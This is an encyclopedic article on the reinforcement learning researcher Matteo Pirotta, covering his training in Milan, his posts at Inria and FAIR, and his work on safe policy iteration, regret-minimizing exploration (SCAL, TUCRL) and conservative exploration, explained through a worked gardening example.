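# Matteo Pirotta: Career and Research in Reinforcement Learning

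## Career, supervisors, collaborators and students

Matteo Pirotta is a research scientist in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by acting and receiving rewards. He works in Paris at FAIR, the laboratory that began as Facebook AI Research and now belongs to Meta. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) listed FAIR as his affiliation in February 2026. The entry *Matteo Pirotta* in an online database of computer science authors lists at least 80 papers between 2011 and 2025. Much of that work concerns three problems: how to update a decision rule without making it worse, how to limit the reward lost while exploring, and how to train one model that can control a humanoid body in tasks it never trained for.

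### The basic concepts of reinforcement learning

Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) describe reinforcement learning as a general framework for building agents, physical or virtual, that perform a task by making decisions without human supervision. Their examples include backgammon, Go, dialogue systems and acrobatic helicopter flight. The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

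Suppose a gardener keeps a vegetable bed on the far side of town. Each morning the soil is either moist or dry (the states), and the gardener either goes to water it or stays home (the actions). A morning with moist soil earns 6 points because the vegetables grow, a morning with dry soil earns nothing, and each trip subtracts 5 points for the effort. Watering guarantees moist soil the next morning. If the gardener stays home, moist soil has a 50% chance of drying out overnight, and dry soil stays dry.

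A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Never water" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin when the soil is dry". The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. Tomorrow's reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the next day's by γ², and so on. Because the return depends on chance, policies are compared by their average return, called the expected return. Farebrother and colleagues give another interpretation of the discount, in which the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. If γ is 0.8, the gardening lasts five days on average.

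The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under "never water", a dry bed is worth 0. A moist bed earns 6 today and has an even chance of being moist tomorrow, so V(moist) = 6 + 0.8 × ½ × V(moist), which comes to 10. The action value Q(s, a) allows for one departure from the policy. Pirotta (2021) defines it in his teaching slides, *Exploration in Deep RL*, as the expected discounted sum of rewards after starting in state s, taking action a, and following the policy from then on. Watering a dry bed once and then never again is worth −5 + 0.8 × 10 = 3. Doing the same with a moist bed is worth 6 − 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.

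The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. Here watering has an advantage of +3 when the soil is dry and −1 when it is moist.

Policy iteration uses these numbers directly. It estimates the value of the current policy, changes the policy to favor the actions it estimates are better, and repeats. The gardener would switch to watering only when the soil is dry. Under the new policy, a moist bed is worth about 14.3 and a dry one about 6.4. No further change improves these values, so the policy is optimal.

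Policy gradient methods change the policy in smaller steps. They describe it with adjustable parameters, such as the probability of watering a dry bed, and move these in the direction that raises expected return. If the gardener leaves moist soil alone, a dry bed is worth 4.5 when that probability is 50% and 5 when it is 60%, so the method would raise the probability. This suits robots, where an action may be a set of motor torques rather than a choice from a short list.

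So far we have treated the probabilities and rewards as known. A learning agent has to estimate them from samples, and a wrong estimate can lead it to a worse policy. Suppose odd weather led the gardener to estimate the advantage of watering moist soil at +1 instead of −1. Policy iteration would then switch to watering every day, which makes a moist bed worth 5 and a dry one −1, both lower than under the lazy policy the gardener started with. Pirotta's doctoral work on safe policy iteration deals with steps of this kind. Collecting samples also takes effort, since every experiment requires a trip across town, and this problem became his main subject after he left Milan.

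### Politecnico di Milano

Pirotta trained at Politecnico di Milano, where he began his longest research association, with the computer scientist Marcello Restelli. Restelli's *Curriculum Vitae* lists, among the honors of students he supervised, a 2013 honorable mention from AIxIA, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, for the master's thesis of Pirotta and Alessio Pecorino. Restelli then supervised Pirotta's doctorate jointly with Luca Bascetta, a professor in the same department.

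Restelli dates Pirotta's doctorate to 2012–2015, but according to the speaker biography on Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Matteo Pirotta* page, he received the degree in 2016, which is also the year listed for the thesis in the author database. Restelli's dates probably cover the years of supervised research, and 2016 is probably when the degree was formally awarded, though neither Restelli nor the conference explains the difference.

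The title of Pirotta's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning: from Theory to Algorithms*, deliberately puts theory first. According to the summary in Politecnico di Milano's *PhD Yearbook* (2016), he meant to derive theoretical results and then build algorithms from them, whereas researchers more commonly start with an algorithm and analyze it afterwards. The summary also gives a practical reason for wanting guarantees. Engineers who run industrial robots, nuclear plants or dams are used to classical control theory, which emphasizes stability and robustness, and they see learning methods as uncontrollable and somewhat "magical". An algorithm with a proven performance guarantee and a limit on how much it changes over time might change their minds.

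The first part of the thesis concerns such guarantees. The second covers tasks with several objectives, such as running a dam for both electricity and irrigation, or choosing a dose that balances a drug's benefit against its side effects. These tasks may have no single best policy, so the aim is to find a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Pirotta proposed two gradient methods that find such policies one by one, and a third that improves an approximation of the entire set in a single run.

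The third part is about inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally requires someone to design a reward by hand, which the summary calls "not always trivial and sometimes frustrating". Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the reward from observed behavior. For example, one could watch the gardener's trips and infer how much a moist bed is worth relative to the effort of a trip. Pirotta connected this to the second part. If the unknown reward is a weighted sum of several known quantities, finding the weights is closely related to finding how the observed agent trades off several objectives. He also gave an algorithm, GIRL, that does not require the reward to be a weighted sum.

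In 2016, the thesis won the prize of the Dimitri N. Chorafas Foundation and an honorable mention in the 2015 Distinguished Dissertation Award of EurAI, the European association for artificial intelligence. Politecnico di Milano's *PhD Yearbook* (2017) lists the Chorafas prize among the awards its doctoral students obtained in 2016. The headline of the department's announcement, Politecnico di Milano's *Matteo Pirotta received the AI Dissertation Award 2015* (2016), overstates the EurAI honor, but the text describes a special mention, in agreement with Restelli.

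Pirotta stayed in Milan for a first postdoctoral post. During this period, Pirotta and Carlo D'Eramo co-advised Tosatto's master's thesis, *Boosted Fitted Q-Iteration* (2016), with Restelli as advisor. The four published a paper under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2017.

### Inria Lille and Facebook

Pirotta next joined SequeL, a machine learning team at the Lille center of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. His home page says he stayed almost two years, so he must have started around the end of 2016. His subject shifted there. In July 2017 he spoke at Berkeley on minimizing regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, and in April 2018 he gave talks on exploration at Politecnico di Milano, Facebook in Paris and Google in Zurich.

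On July 30, 2018, Pirotta announced that Inria Lille had selected him for a post as *chargé de recherche*, a permanent research position in the French public system, and that he would join Facebook AI Research in Paris that October. He has been at the Facebook laboratory, whose parent company is now called Meta, since then.

### Collaborators and students

Pirotta continued to publish with Restelli after his doctorate, including after he moved to France. Their joint papers from 2015 to 2017 cover policy gradients, multi-objective learning and inverse reinforcement learning. Matteo Papini, who began a doctorate with Restelli in 2017, is the first author of a paper from that year on choosing how much data to collect before each safe policy gradient step. Pirotta was Papini's co-author rather than his co-supervisor, since Restelli names no second supervisor.

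Alessandro Lazaric connects Pirotta's time in Milan to his later posts at Inria Lille and Facebook. Lazaric was an earlier doctoral student of Restelli's, from 2005 to 2008, and then became a researcher at Inria Lille. He was at Facebook by the time he and Pirotta organized a workshop together in 2018, and Pirotta followed within months. They were still publishing together in February 2026, both at FAIR.

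In Lille, Pirotta worked closely with Ronan Fruit, a doctoral student in SequeL, and the two developed a Python library for exploration algorithms. Fruit's official supervisors were Daniil Ryabko and Lazaric, but the acknowledgments in his thesis suggest that Pirotta, then a postdoc, also did a lot of informal supervision. Fruit (2019), in *Exploration–exploitation dilemma in Reinforcement Learning under various form of prior knowledge*, thanks Pirotta, in Italian, for more than two years of encouragement, a steady supply of research ideas, and help with LaTeX, Linux, git and Python.

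Pirotta also collaborated with Jean Tarbouriech, who defended a doctorate in July 2022 supervised by Philippe Preux, Lazaric and Michal Valko. In *Goal-Oriented Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Tarbouriech (2022) lists Pirotta first among the collaborators and thanks him for helping to "push a paper over the finish line". Several of their joint papers concern agents that must reach a goal state at the lowest expected cost. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning publications, lists four of their joint papers from 2020, including work on exploration without a fixed goal and on attacks against learning systems.

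Evrard Garcelon, by contrast, was formally a student of Pirotta's. A personal page from the third year of Garcelon's doctorate lists Pirotta and Vianney Perchet as co-advisors and says the research was split between FAIR in Paris and CREST, the research center attached to the ENSAE school of statistics and economics. Garcelon describes the topic as exploration under constraints of privacy, security or performance, and the papers with Pirotta in ML Anthology cover all three. One 2020 paper is on conservative exploration, which limits how far a learner may fall behind an existing policy. Another studies adversarial attacks on bandit algorithms, which learn to choose among options without tracking changes of state. Papers in 2021 and 2022, both with Perchet, address the privacy of the people whose data the algorithm uses.

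Pirotta's more recent collaborators work on models that can perform many tasks after a single round of training. One of them, Andrea Tirinzoni, wrote a doctoral thesis under Restelli in Milan, *Exploiting Structure for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), on how an agent can reuse what it has learned in other tasks. Another, Ahmed Touati, had already worked with Fruit before 2020, during Fruit's internship at FAIR's Montreal laboratory. By February 2026 both were at FAIR with Pirotta.

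Jesse Farebrother, first author of the paper that gives those affiliations, was at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal and did the work at Meta. Farebrother was also first author of *Temporal Difference Flows*, a 2025 paper that Pirotta co-wrote and that the later paper builds on. Both papers train models to predict the states an agent will reach many steps ahead, and the later one uses those predictions to chain existing policies into longer plans. There is no record of Pirotta supervising Farebrother.

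### Teaching and organizing

Most of Pirotta's teaching has dealt with the dilemma between exploration (trying actions to learn about them) and exploitation (using what one already knows). He gave a tutorial on it with Fruit and Lazaric at the 2019 Algorithmic Learning Theory conference, and another with Lazaric and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh at the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Between the two, he taught policy gradients at a summer school in Lille. In February 2020 he spent two weeks in Ghana teaching reinforcement learning in the machine intelligence program of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which he called "a wonderful and enriching experience".

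Pirotta was an organizer of the 14th European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in 2018. That year he also organized a workshop on prediction and generative models with Lazaric; the other organizers included Roberto Calandra and Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Martin Riedmiller of DeepMind. He was a guest host of the online RL Theory Seminar in 2021 and co-organized an ICML workshop on responsible decision making in dynamic environments in 2022. His home page and conference biography contain no statement on AI risk, alignment or governance.

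## Policy updates guaranteed not to make an agent worse

Policy iteration with exact action values never makes a policy worse, but with estimated values it can cycle between policies. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a corridor of four cells. The two middle cells earn a point, so the best policy is to walk toward the middle from either end. When value estimates were restricted to quadratic curves, policy iteration alternated between two policies, neither of which was the best.

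The greedy update can make a policy worse because it switches completely to whichever action looks best, and a small error in the value estimates can change which action that is. If no value estimate is off by more than ε, one greedy update can lower the value of a state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). When the discount factor γ is 0.99, this limit is 198 times ε, so even a small error could cause a large loss.

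### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed moving only part of the way toward the greedy policy. In their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, the new policy is (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, the agent follows the old policy nine times in ten and the greedy one otherwise.

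A partial step can help even when the greedy policy is wrong in some states. The greedy policy's expected advantage is the advantage of its actions averaged over the states that the current policy visits. If this average is positive, a small enough α raises the expected return. A larger α takes the agent to other states, where the average may no longer apply. The gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible loss grows roughly with α².

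When the gardener from the previous section started from a moist bed, switching fully from never watering to daily watering cut the return from 10 points to 5. But under the lazy policy, watering has an advantage of +3 when the bed is dry and −1 when it is moist. The bed is dry two thirds of the time (counting later days for less), so the expected advantage of daily watering is 5/3. A gardener who waters with a 5% chance each morning can expect about 10.4 points.

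Kakade and Langford also calculated a step size that is guaranteed to improve the policy. For rewards between 0 and R, it is α = (1 − γ)²A/(4R), where A is the expected advantage. This step is very small because the formula allows for the worst case, in which the greedy policy differs completely from the old one and a wrong action loses as much reward as possible. The method may therefore need many updates, with an upper limit of 720,000 for rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01. It also requires restarting the agent from a chosen distribution of states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical machine.

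### Safe policy iteration

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, kept the mixing but looked for a tighter bound and therefore a larger step. "Safe" here means monotonic improvement: each new policy has an expected return at least as high as the one before. The bound, in the sharper form that Metelli and colleagues gave it in 2021, is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ A/(1 − γ) − [γ/(1 − γ)²] × D × S/2

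The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the current policy, π′ is the new one, and J is the expected return, averaged over starting states.
- A is the expected advantage of π′, the sum over states of d(s) × a(s). Here d(s) is the share of discounted time that π spends in state s, and a(s) is the average advantage over π of the actions that π′ takes there.
- D is the size of the change in policy. In each state, add up the absolute changes in the action probabilities, then average over states with the weights d(s). D runs from 0 (no change) to 2 (a complete change everywhere).
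- S is the span of the advantages, meaning the largest a(s) minus the smallest.

The first term is the improvement the agent would get if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The second is a penalty for visiting different states. The proof starts from an exact identity, due to Kakade and Langford: the improvement equals the average of a(s) over the states the *new* policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Nobody knows those visits in advance, so the proof substitutes the old policy's visits and bounds the error. The two sets of visits can differ by at most γD/(1 − γ), and each unit of difference can lower the average by at most S/2.

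If π′ is a mixture with coefficient α, then A, D and S all shrink in proportion to α. The bound becomes a quadratic in α, with its peak at

α* = (1 − γ)A/(γDS)

where A, D and S now describe the full switch to the target policy. The guaranteed gain at the peak is A²/(2γDS). If α* exceeds 1, the algorithm switches completely. It then evaluates the new policy, picks a new target and repeats, stopping when no available target has a positive expected advantage.

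Suppose the gardener now has correct values. The greedy target is to water only when the soil is dry, which has an expected advantage of A = ⅔ × 3 = 2. The policy changes only in the dry state, where it changes completely, so D = ⅔ × 2 = 4/3, and S = 3 − 0 = 3. With γ = 0.8, the best step is α* = 0.2 × 2/(0.8 × 4/3 × 3) = 0.125. The gardener then waters a dry bed one morning in eight, for a guaranteed gain of 4/(2 × 0.8 × 4/3 × 3) = 0.625 points.

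| Update | Share of greedy policy | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 0.18% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Safe policy iteration, 2013 bound | 8.3% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Safe policy iteration, 2021 bound | 12.5% | 0.625 | 1.07 |
| Full greedy switch | 100% | none from this bound | 4.29 |

The first row adds 5 points to every reward because Kakade and Langford's formula requires nonnegative rewards. This does not change the advantages. The 2013 bound gives a smaller step because it uses the value of D at the state where the policy changes most, which is 2 here instead of 4/3.

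The table also shows that when the values are exact, the full switch is harmless and the safe methods miss most of the available gain, because they guard against errors that aren't there. They catch up over repeated updates. As the policy approaches its target, D and S shrink along with A, so α* grows. In this example, each update adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of watering a dry bed, and the gardener reaches the optimal policy in exactly eight updates. Conservative policy iteration gets closer to that policy without ever reaching it, because its step shrinks with A and nothing offsets this. Metelli and colleagues proved that the single-coefficient method reaches the optimum in a finite number of updates, provided there is only one optimal policy and every policy visits every state.

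The guarantee needs a safety margin when the values are estimated. The algorithm subtracts the largest plausible error from the estimated expected advantage before choosing α, and stops when the estimate no longer exceeds that error. The improvement is then guaranteed only with high probability.

Another drawback of a single coefficient is that it moves the policy toward the target in good and bad states alike. The 2013 paper therefore included a second algorithm, which uses a separate coefficient for each state and leaves the policy unchanged wherever the target has no advantage. The 2021 version added a third, with a coefficient for each action in each state, so that it can shift probability from the worst actions to the best. The second and third algorithms are identical when there are only two actions. Both use a looser bound, because the sharper one is hard to maximize over so many coefficients.

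### Chain walk, prison and Blackjack

Metelli and colleagues first compared the methods on a 50-cell corridor with exact values. A move went in the intended direction 90% of the time, and the agent earned a point on entering either of two cells, one a quarter of the way from each end. Starting from a random policy, policy iteration found the best policy in one update. The single-coefficient method took 44 updates and the per-state method more than 100. With the looser bound, the single-coefficient method needed almost 300, so most of its speed came from the sharper bound. Conservative policy iteration was by far the slowest.

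The order changed when the methods had to estimate values from samples. In a four-cell corridor with a discount factor of 0.5, averaged over ten runs with the finest of four error tolerances, the results were:

| Method | Updates | Final return (best possible: 1.8) | Simulated moves per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.593 | 1.9 million |
| Safe, single coefficient | 16.5 | 1.601 | 1.9 million |
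| Safe, coefficient per state | 15 | 1.8 | 13.3 million |

Only the per-state method found the best policy, but it used about 200 million simulated moves in a world with four cells and two actions. The single-coefficient method used about 32 million and stopped before reaching the best policy. With a coarser tolerance and a discount factor of 0.65, it stopped at a return of 1.49 when the best possible was 2.57, so a method guaranteed not to make a policy worse can still stop far from the best one.

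The prison is a five-by-five grid with penalties in the outer cells and a larger one in the center, and entering any of these cells ends the run. The agent has four actions and noisy movement, and it does best by staying in the eight free cells. The sample sizes the theory requires were impractical, so the researchers used much smaller ones, and the formal guarantee did not cover these runs. Policy iteration oscillated, while the per-action method did best among the safe algorithms and reached optimal behavior with little variation over ten runs. Each of its updates needed 260,050 moves, compared with 10,000 for the single-coefficient method.

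A simpler method, conservative policy iteration with a constant α, solved the four-cell corridor very quickly when α was 0.5. In the prison, with α at 0.05, it soon reached a return only slightly below that of the per-action method. It has no guarantee, and α has to be chosen by trying several values, but these results suggest that much of the benefit comes from mixing policies and that the exact formula for the step size matters less.

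The Blackjack test had 260 states, defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether an ace counted as 11. The player could hit, stand or double. The researchers deliberately allowed only three target policies, including one that mostly stands and one that mostly hits. Policy iteration oscillated among the three, while the single-coefficient methods settled on a blend of them. The per-state and per-action methods learned faster and found policies that no such blend can express. The single-coefficient methods would have needed about 10⁷³ target policies to have the same range. The researchers also set the discount factor at 0.8 to keep the penalty from making the algorithms overcautious, although a hand of Blackjack gives no reason to value later rewards less.

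### Safe policy gradients

Mixing policies suits problems with few states. For robots, Pirotta applied the same idea to policy gradients, where the step size determines how far each update moves the policy's parameters. The method in a paper he presented at the NIPS conference in 2013 sets the step size by maximizing a lower bound on improvement. It applies to Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. In 2015, Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta derived safe steps for Lipschitz MDPs, in which small changes of state or action cause only small changes in rewards and transitions. The method in the 2017 paper with Matteo Papini, again for Gaussian policies, adapts both the step size and the batch size, the number of trial runs the agent collects before each update.

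*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019; journal version 2022) extended the guarantee to a wider class of policies. It requires bounded rewards and a "smoothing" policy, whose action probabilities respond to its parameters in a controlled way. In every state, ψ limits the average size, over actions, of the gradient of the log-probability, κ limits the average square of that size, and ξ limits the average size of the log-probability's matrix of second derivatives. Gaussian policies qualify, as do softmax policies, a common choice for discrete actions.

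Under these conditions the slope of the expected return cannot change faster than a constant

L = [R/(1 − γ)²] × [2γψ²/(1 − γ) + κ + ξ]

where R is now the largest absolute reward. Someone walking uphill in fog could use such a limit: knowing the slope underfoot and how quickly it can change, they can work out how far they can walk before the path might turn down. The guaranteed gain is largest with a step size of 1/L, and it equals the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L.

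The steps can be tiny. If R, ψ, κ and ξ are all 1, the step size is 1/2,000 when γ is 0.9 and roughly 1/2,000,000 when γ is 0.99. The formula is based on the sharpest possible curve anywhere in the space of policies, although most of that space may be much flatter.

The agent also has to estimate the gradient from trial runs, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. If the error is at most e with high probability and the estimated gradient has length g, the best step size is (1 − e/g)/L and the guaranteed gain is (g − e)²/(2L). When e is as large as g, no step is safe and the agent must collect more data. The guaranteed gain per run is highest when e is half of g, which makes the step size half of what it would be with an exact gradient. The gradient shrinks near an optimum, so each further improvement takes more runs.

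Papini and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward signal fully encodes danger, and they require that no update lower the expected return. On that assumption, they argue, an agent that starts with a safe policy will keep to safe ones. But if watering the vegetables floods a neighbor's cellar and the reward does not count this, the floods can become more frequent without violating the guarantee. Expected return is also an average, so even with a complete reward, a robot that walks faster but occasionally falls down the stairs may have a higher expected return than a slow one that never falls. A bad starting policy may also stay bad, since the guarantee only prevents an expected loss of return and does not rule out harm.

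### TRPO, PPO and Reliable Policy Iteration

The best-known methods derived from conservative policy iteration do not keep its strict guarantee. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, starts from a similar bound, but the penalty in that bound would make its steps too small to be practical. TRPO instead keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies within a threshold that the user sets. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As Metelli and colleagues point out, Pirotta's 2013 gradient paper had already used it to simplify its bound, and TRPO was among the later methods that did the same. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, is simpler and removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio. Both methods usually improve the policy, and they learn much faster than they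 would with steps small enough to guarantee improvement, but any single update can make the policy worse.

In larger problems, cautious steps alone are not enough to guarantee improvement, because the guarantees of conservative and safe policy iteration depend on accurate values for essentially every action in every state. An agent with too many states to list has to use function approximation, a formula or neural network that estimates values from features of the state. This function may not be able to represent the true values however much data the agent collects, and the size of the error is usually unknown.

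Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, changed how the agent estimates values. Their algorithm, Reliable Policy Iteration, considers only estimates that satisfy two conditions for every state and action, instead of looking for the closest fit to the true values. The new estimate must be at least as high as the previous one, and it must not exceed its own one-step forecast, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows under the current policy. The second condition keeps the estimate from exceeding the true value. The algorithm takes the qualifying estimate farthest from the previous one and then updates the policy greedily.

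The result is a lower bound on the agent's performance that never decreases, whatever type of function estimates the values. A conservative variant mixes policies as safe policy iteration does and adds a bound on each update. When the function can represent the values exactly, this second bound reduces to the one Metelli and colleagues proved. Otherwise it compares the new policy's true value with the *estimated* value of the old one, so the true return may still drop from one update to the next, though not below the lower bound on performance.

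In an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and 50 possible orders, Reliable Policy Iteration had the best average final return over 100 runs, ahead of conservative and single-coefficient safe policy iteration. The value estimates of those two were very close to the true values, but this did not lead to better policies. Reliable Policy Iteration also led in a 50-cell corridor, where Eshwar and colleagues reported results only for the best-performing of ten random feature sets.

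Eshwar and colleagues also built a neural-network version for simulated robots and compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In a two-legged walking task, its average final return was 320, against 200 for DDPG. The proof does not strictly apply to this version, because it enforces the two conditions only through a penalty during training, and its estimates sometimes rose above the actual returns early on. The exact algorithm requires the transition probabilities to check its conditions, and it can stall if the function cannot express a better estimate. Eshwar and colleagues accept stalling because updating anyway might make the policy worse.

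## Exploration with a bounded cost

Safe policy iteration gathers as much data as it needs before each update. An agent that learns while acting has no separate data-collection stage, so it has to balance exploration and exploitation at every step, and the most informative action is often not the most rewarding. In Lille and then at Facebook, Pirotta worked on limiting the reward lost while the agent learns.

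### Regret and optimism

After T steps, this loss, or regret, is

R(T) = T × g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where g* is the long-run average reward per step of the best policy, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent actually received. This version does not discount later rewards. The gardener's best policy, watering only when the soil is dry, averages about 2.33 points a day. Watering every day averages 1 point, so 30 days of it produce a regret of 40.

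The growth of regret over time shows whether the agent is learning. If regret is linear, meaning proportional to T, the agent loses as much per step after a million steps as at the start. If regret grows as √T, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, and after 10,000 steps it is a tenth of what it was after 100. Logarithmic regret grows even more slowly than √T.

Optimism is one way to keep regret low. UCRL2, which Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, calculates a range of plausible values for every unknown reward and transition probability. The ranges narrow as data accumulate. The algorithm finds the MDP within these ranges that offers the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. It recalculates whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. A gardener following this method who had never left a moist bed alone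 would assume that it stays moist forever and earns 6 points a day. Staying home would be the best choice if that were true, but it is false, and a few dry mornings correct the estimate.

With S states and A actions, UCRL2's regret is at most of order D × S × √(AT), ignoring logarithms and the scale of the rewards. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps on the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. For the gardener it is 2, because moist soil takes two days on average to dry out. A version with tighter ranges replaces S√(AT) with √(ΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

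### SCAL: limiting the optimism

The diameter can greatly overstate how much reward a mistake loses. An agent may need 200 steps to get back from a bad state but lose very little reward on the way. The span of the optimal bias is a better measure. A state's bias is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent following the best policy gains or loses by starting there. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. For the gardener, starting with a moist bed instead of a dry one is worth about 7.3 points in total, however long the gardening continues.

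Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCAL, an algorithm that uses a known upper limit c on this span. It works like UCRL2, but when it calculates optimistic values, it caps each one at c above the lowest. An unexplored state can then look only so attractive. The two regret bounds, again ignoring logarithms, are

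UCRL2: r_max × D × √(ΓSAT)

SCAL: max(r_max, c) × √(ΓSAT)

where rewards lie between 0 and r_max. The gardener's rewards cover a range of 11 points, so the first factor would be 22 for UCRL2 and 11 for SCAL. The difference can be far larger. In a test with three states, the agent had only one decision to make, and one of its two options led very occasionally to a state that was in fact poor. The diameter was about 200 and the span about 1. UCRL2 kept choosing that option because the rarely seen state might have been excellent, and in runs of 25 million steps its regret rose in proportion to the diameter. SCAL did better at every value of c tested, and best at the smallest.

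Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari had proved a similar bound in 2009, but nobody had a practical way to run their algorithm. SCAL was the first algorithm with this kind of bound that could be run in practice. It still requires the user to supply c, and if c is below the true span, SCAL may settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### TUCRL: states that cannot be reached

When the list of states includes some that the agent can never reach, the diameter is infinite and UCRL2's bound is meaningless. Such lists are common. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of the video game Breakout, where a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture but cannot arise from a solid wall. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi, passenger and destination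 are unreachable. Optimism fails because the agent assumes that the unseen states are excellent and can never reach them to correct that assumption. UCRL2 therefore keeps searching for them, and its regret is linear.

Their algorithm, TUCRL, needs no limit on the span. Once it has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t, it treats transitions from that state and action to any state it has never visited as impossible. With the taxi's 500 states and six actions, the threshold after three million steps is about 32 tries. Because the threshold rises with t, the algorithm occasionally allows for these transitions again, in case they are rare rather than impossible.

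TUCRL's regret is of order D√(ΓSAT), with D, Γ and S computed over reachable states only, plus a term for an early phase in which regret may be linear. That term is proportional to D² × S³ × A, where S includes the unreachable states. For the taxi, S³A alone is 750 million, so the guarantee is of little use for runs of ordinary length. In the taxi experiment, TUCRL learned while UCRL2's regret grew linearly, but the researchers had narrowed the ranges to a hundredth of their theoretical width. With the unreachable states removed, the two algorithms performed about equally. SCAL did better than TUCRL because it used prior knowledge of the span.

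In problems where every state is reachable, UCRL2's regret eventually becomes logarithmic. If some states are unreachable, TUCRL's regret never becomes logarithmic, and Fruit and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this without prior knowledge. Their proof uses two states, x and y. One action in x leads to y with an unknown probability p, and in y the agent can earn 1 point per step. If p is zero, the agent's best option is to stay in x and earn half a point per step.

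An algorithm with logarithmic regret when p is zero can make only about ln T attempts to reach y in T steps, because each failure reduces its reward. If p is actually 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 1,000 attempts, which at that rate takes around e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Until then it loses half a point per step. Logarithmic regret when y is unreachable therefore means linear regret when y is reachable, for a time exponential in the diameter, which here is 1/p. Fruit and colleagues argue that an algorithm should give up the logarithmic rate, since no one will run it long enough to benefit.

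### Conservative exploration

Optimistic algorithms incur much of their regret early, when they have the least data, and a bound on total regret does not control when the regret occurs. Such early losses would be unacceptable to a company that already has a working policy for setting prices or ordering stock. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Yifan Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy for bandit problems. The learner must at all times have earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what a known baseline policy would have earned. Playing the baseline builds up a margin above this minimum, which allows the learner to explore.

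Suppose the baseline earns 10 points per round and the permitted shortfall α is 10%. After 100 rounds of the baseline the learner has 1,000 points and needs only 900, so its budget is 100. Each further round raises the requirement by 9. If an exploratory round might earn nothing, the learner can afford n of them as long as 1,000 ≥ 900 + 9n, which allows 11. It then has 1 point of budget left and must play the baseline eight more times before it can explore again. It can afford more if it knows that the unfamiliar option is not worthless:

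| Least an exploratory round can earn | Affordable rounds after 100 baseline rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 100 |
| 9 or more | no limit |

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to MDPs, with Lazaric and Pirotta as the other two authors. The extension is difficult because exploration can leave the agent in a bad state, where even the baseline earns less than usual. Returning to the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget at once. They require that, with high probability, at every step t,

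expected reward of the policies followed up to t ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the baseline up to t

with both sides calculated from the same starting state. The condition uses expected rewards because even the best policy sometimes falls behind the baseline through bad luck.

"Safe" here means staying close to a baseline. Unlike monotonic improvement, this lets the agent try policies worse than the last one, as long as they stay within the budget.

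At the start of each episode, their algorithm, CUCRL2, finds the optimistic policy that UCRL2 would follow. It then calculates the lowest reward that policy could earn in any MDP that still fits the data, and does the same for the exploratory policies it used before. It adds these amounts to the reward it earned from the baseline and subtracts an allowance for bad starting states. The calculation assumes the longest possible episode, which the algorithm limits to one step more than the previous episode. If the total would still meet the constraint, the algorithm explores; otherwise it follows the baseline for that episode. It keeps learning during baseline episodes because their data also narrow the set of MDPs that fit.

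CUCRL2 has regret of order √T, like UCRL2. Its extra regret is the time it spends on the baseline multiplied by the gap between the baseline and the best policy. That time can grow as √T, whereas in bandit problems it stays below a constant. In long runs, the upper bound on that time is inversely proportional to α, so halving the permitted shortfall roughly doubles the bound.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that every policy eventually visits every state. The gardener's problem violates this assumption, because a dry bed stays dry forever under "never water". Garcelon and colleagues left open whether the assumption is necessary. They did not need it for tasks with fixed-length episodes, where the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

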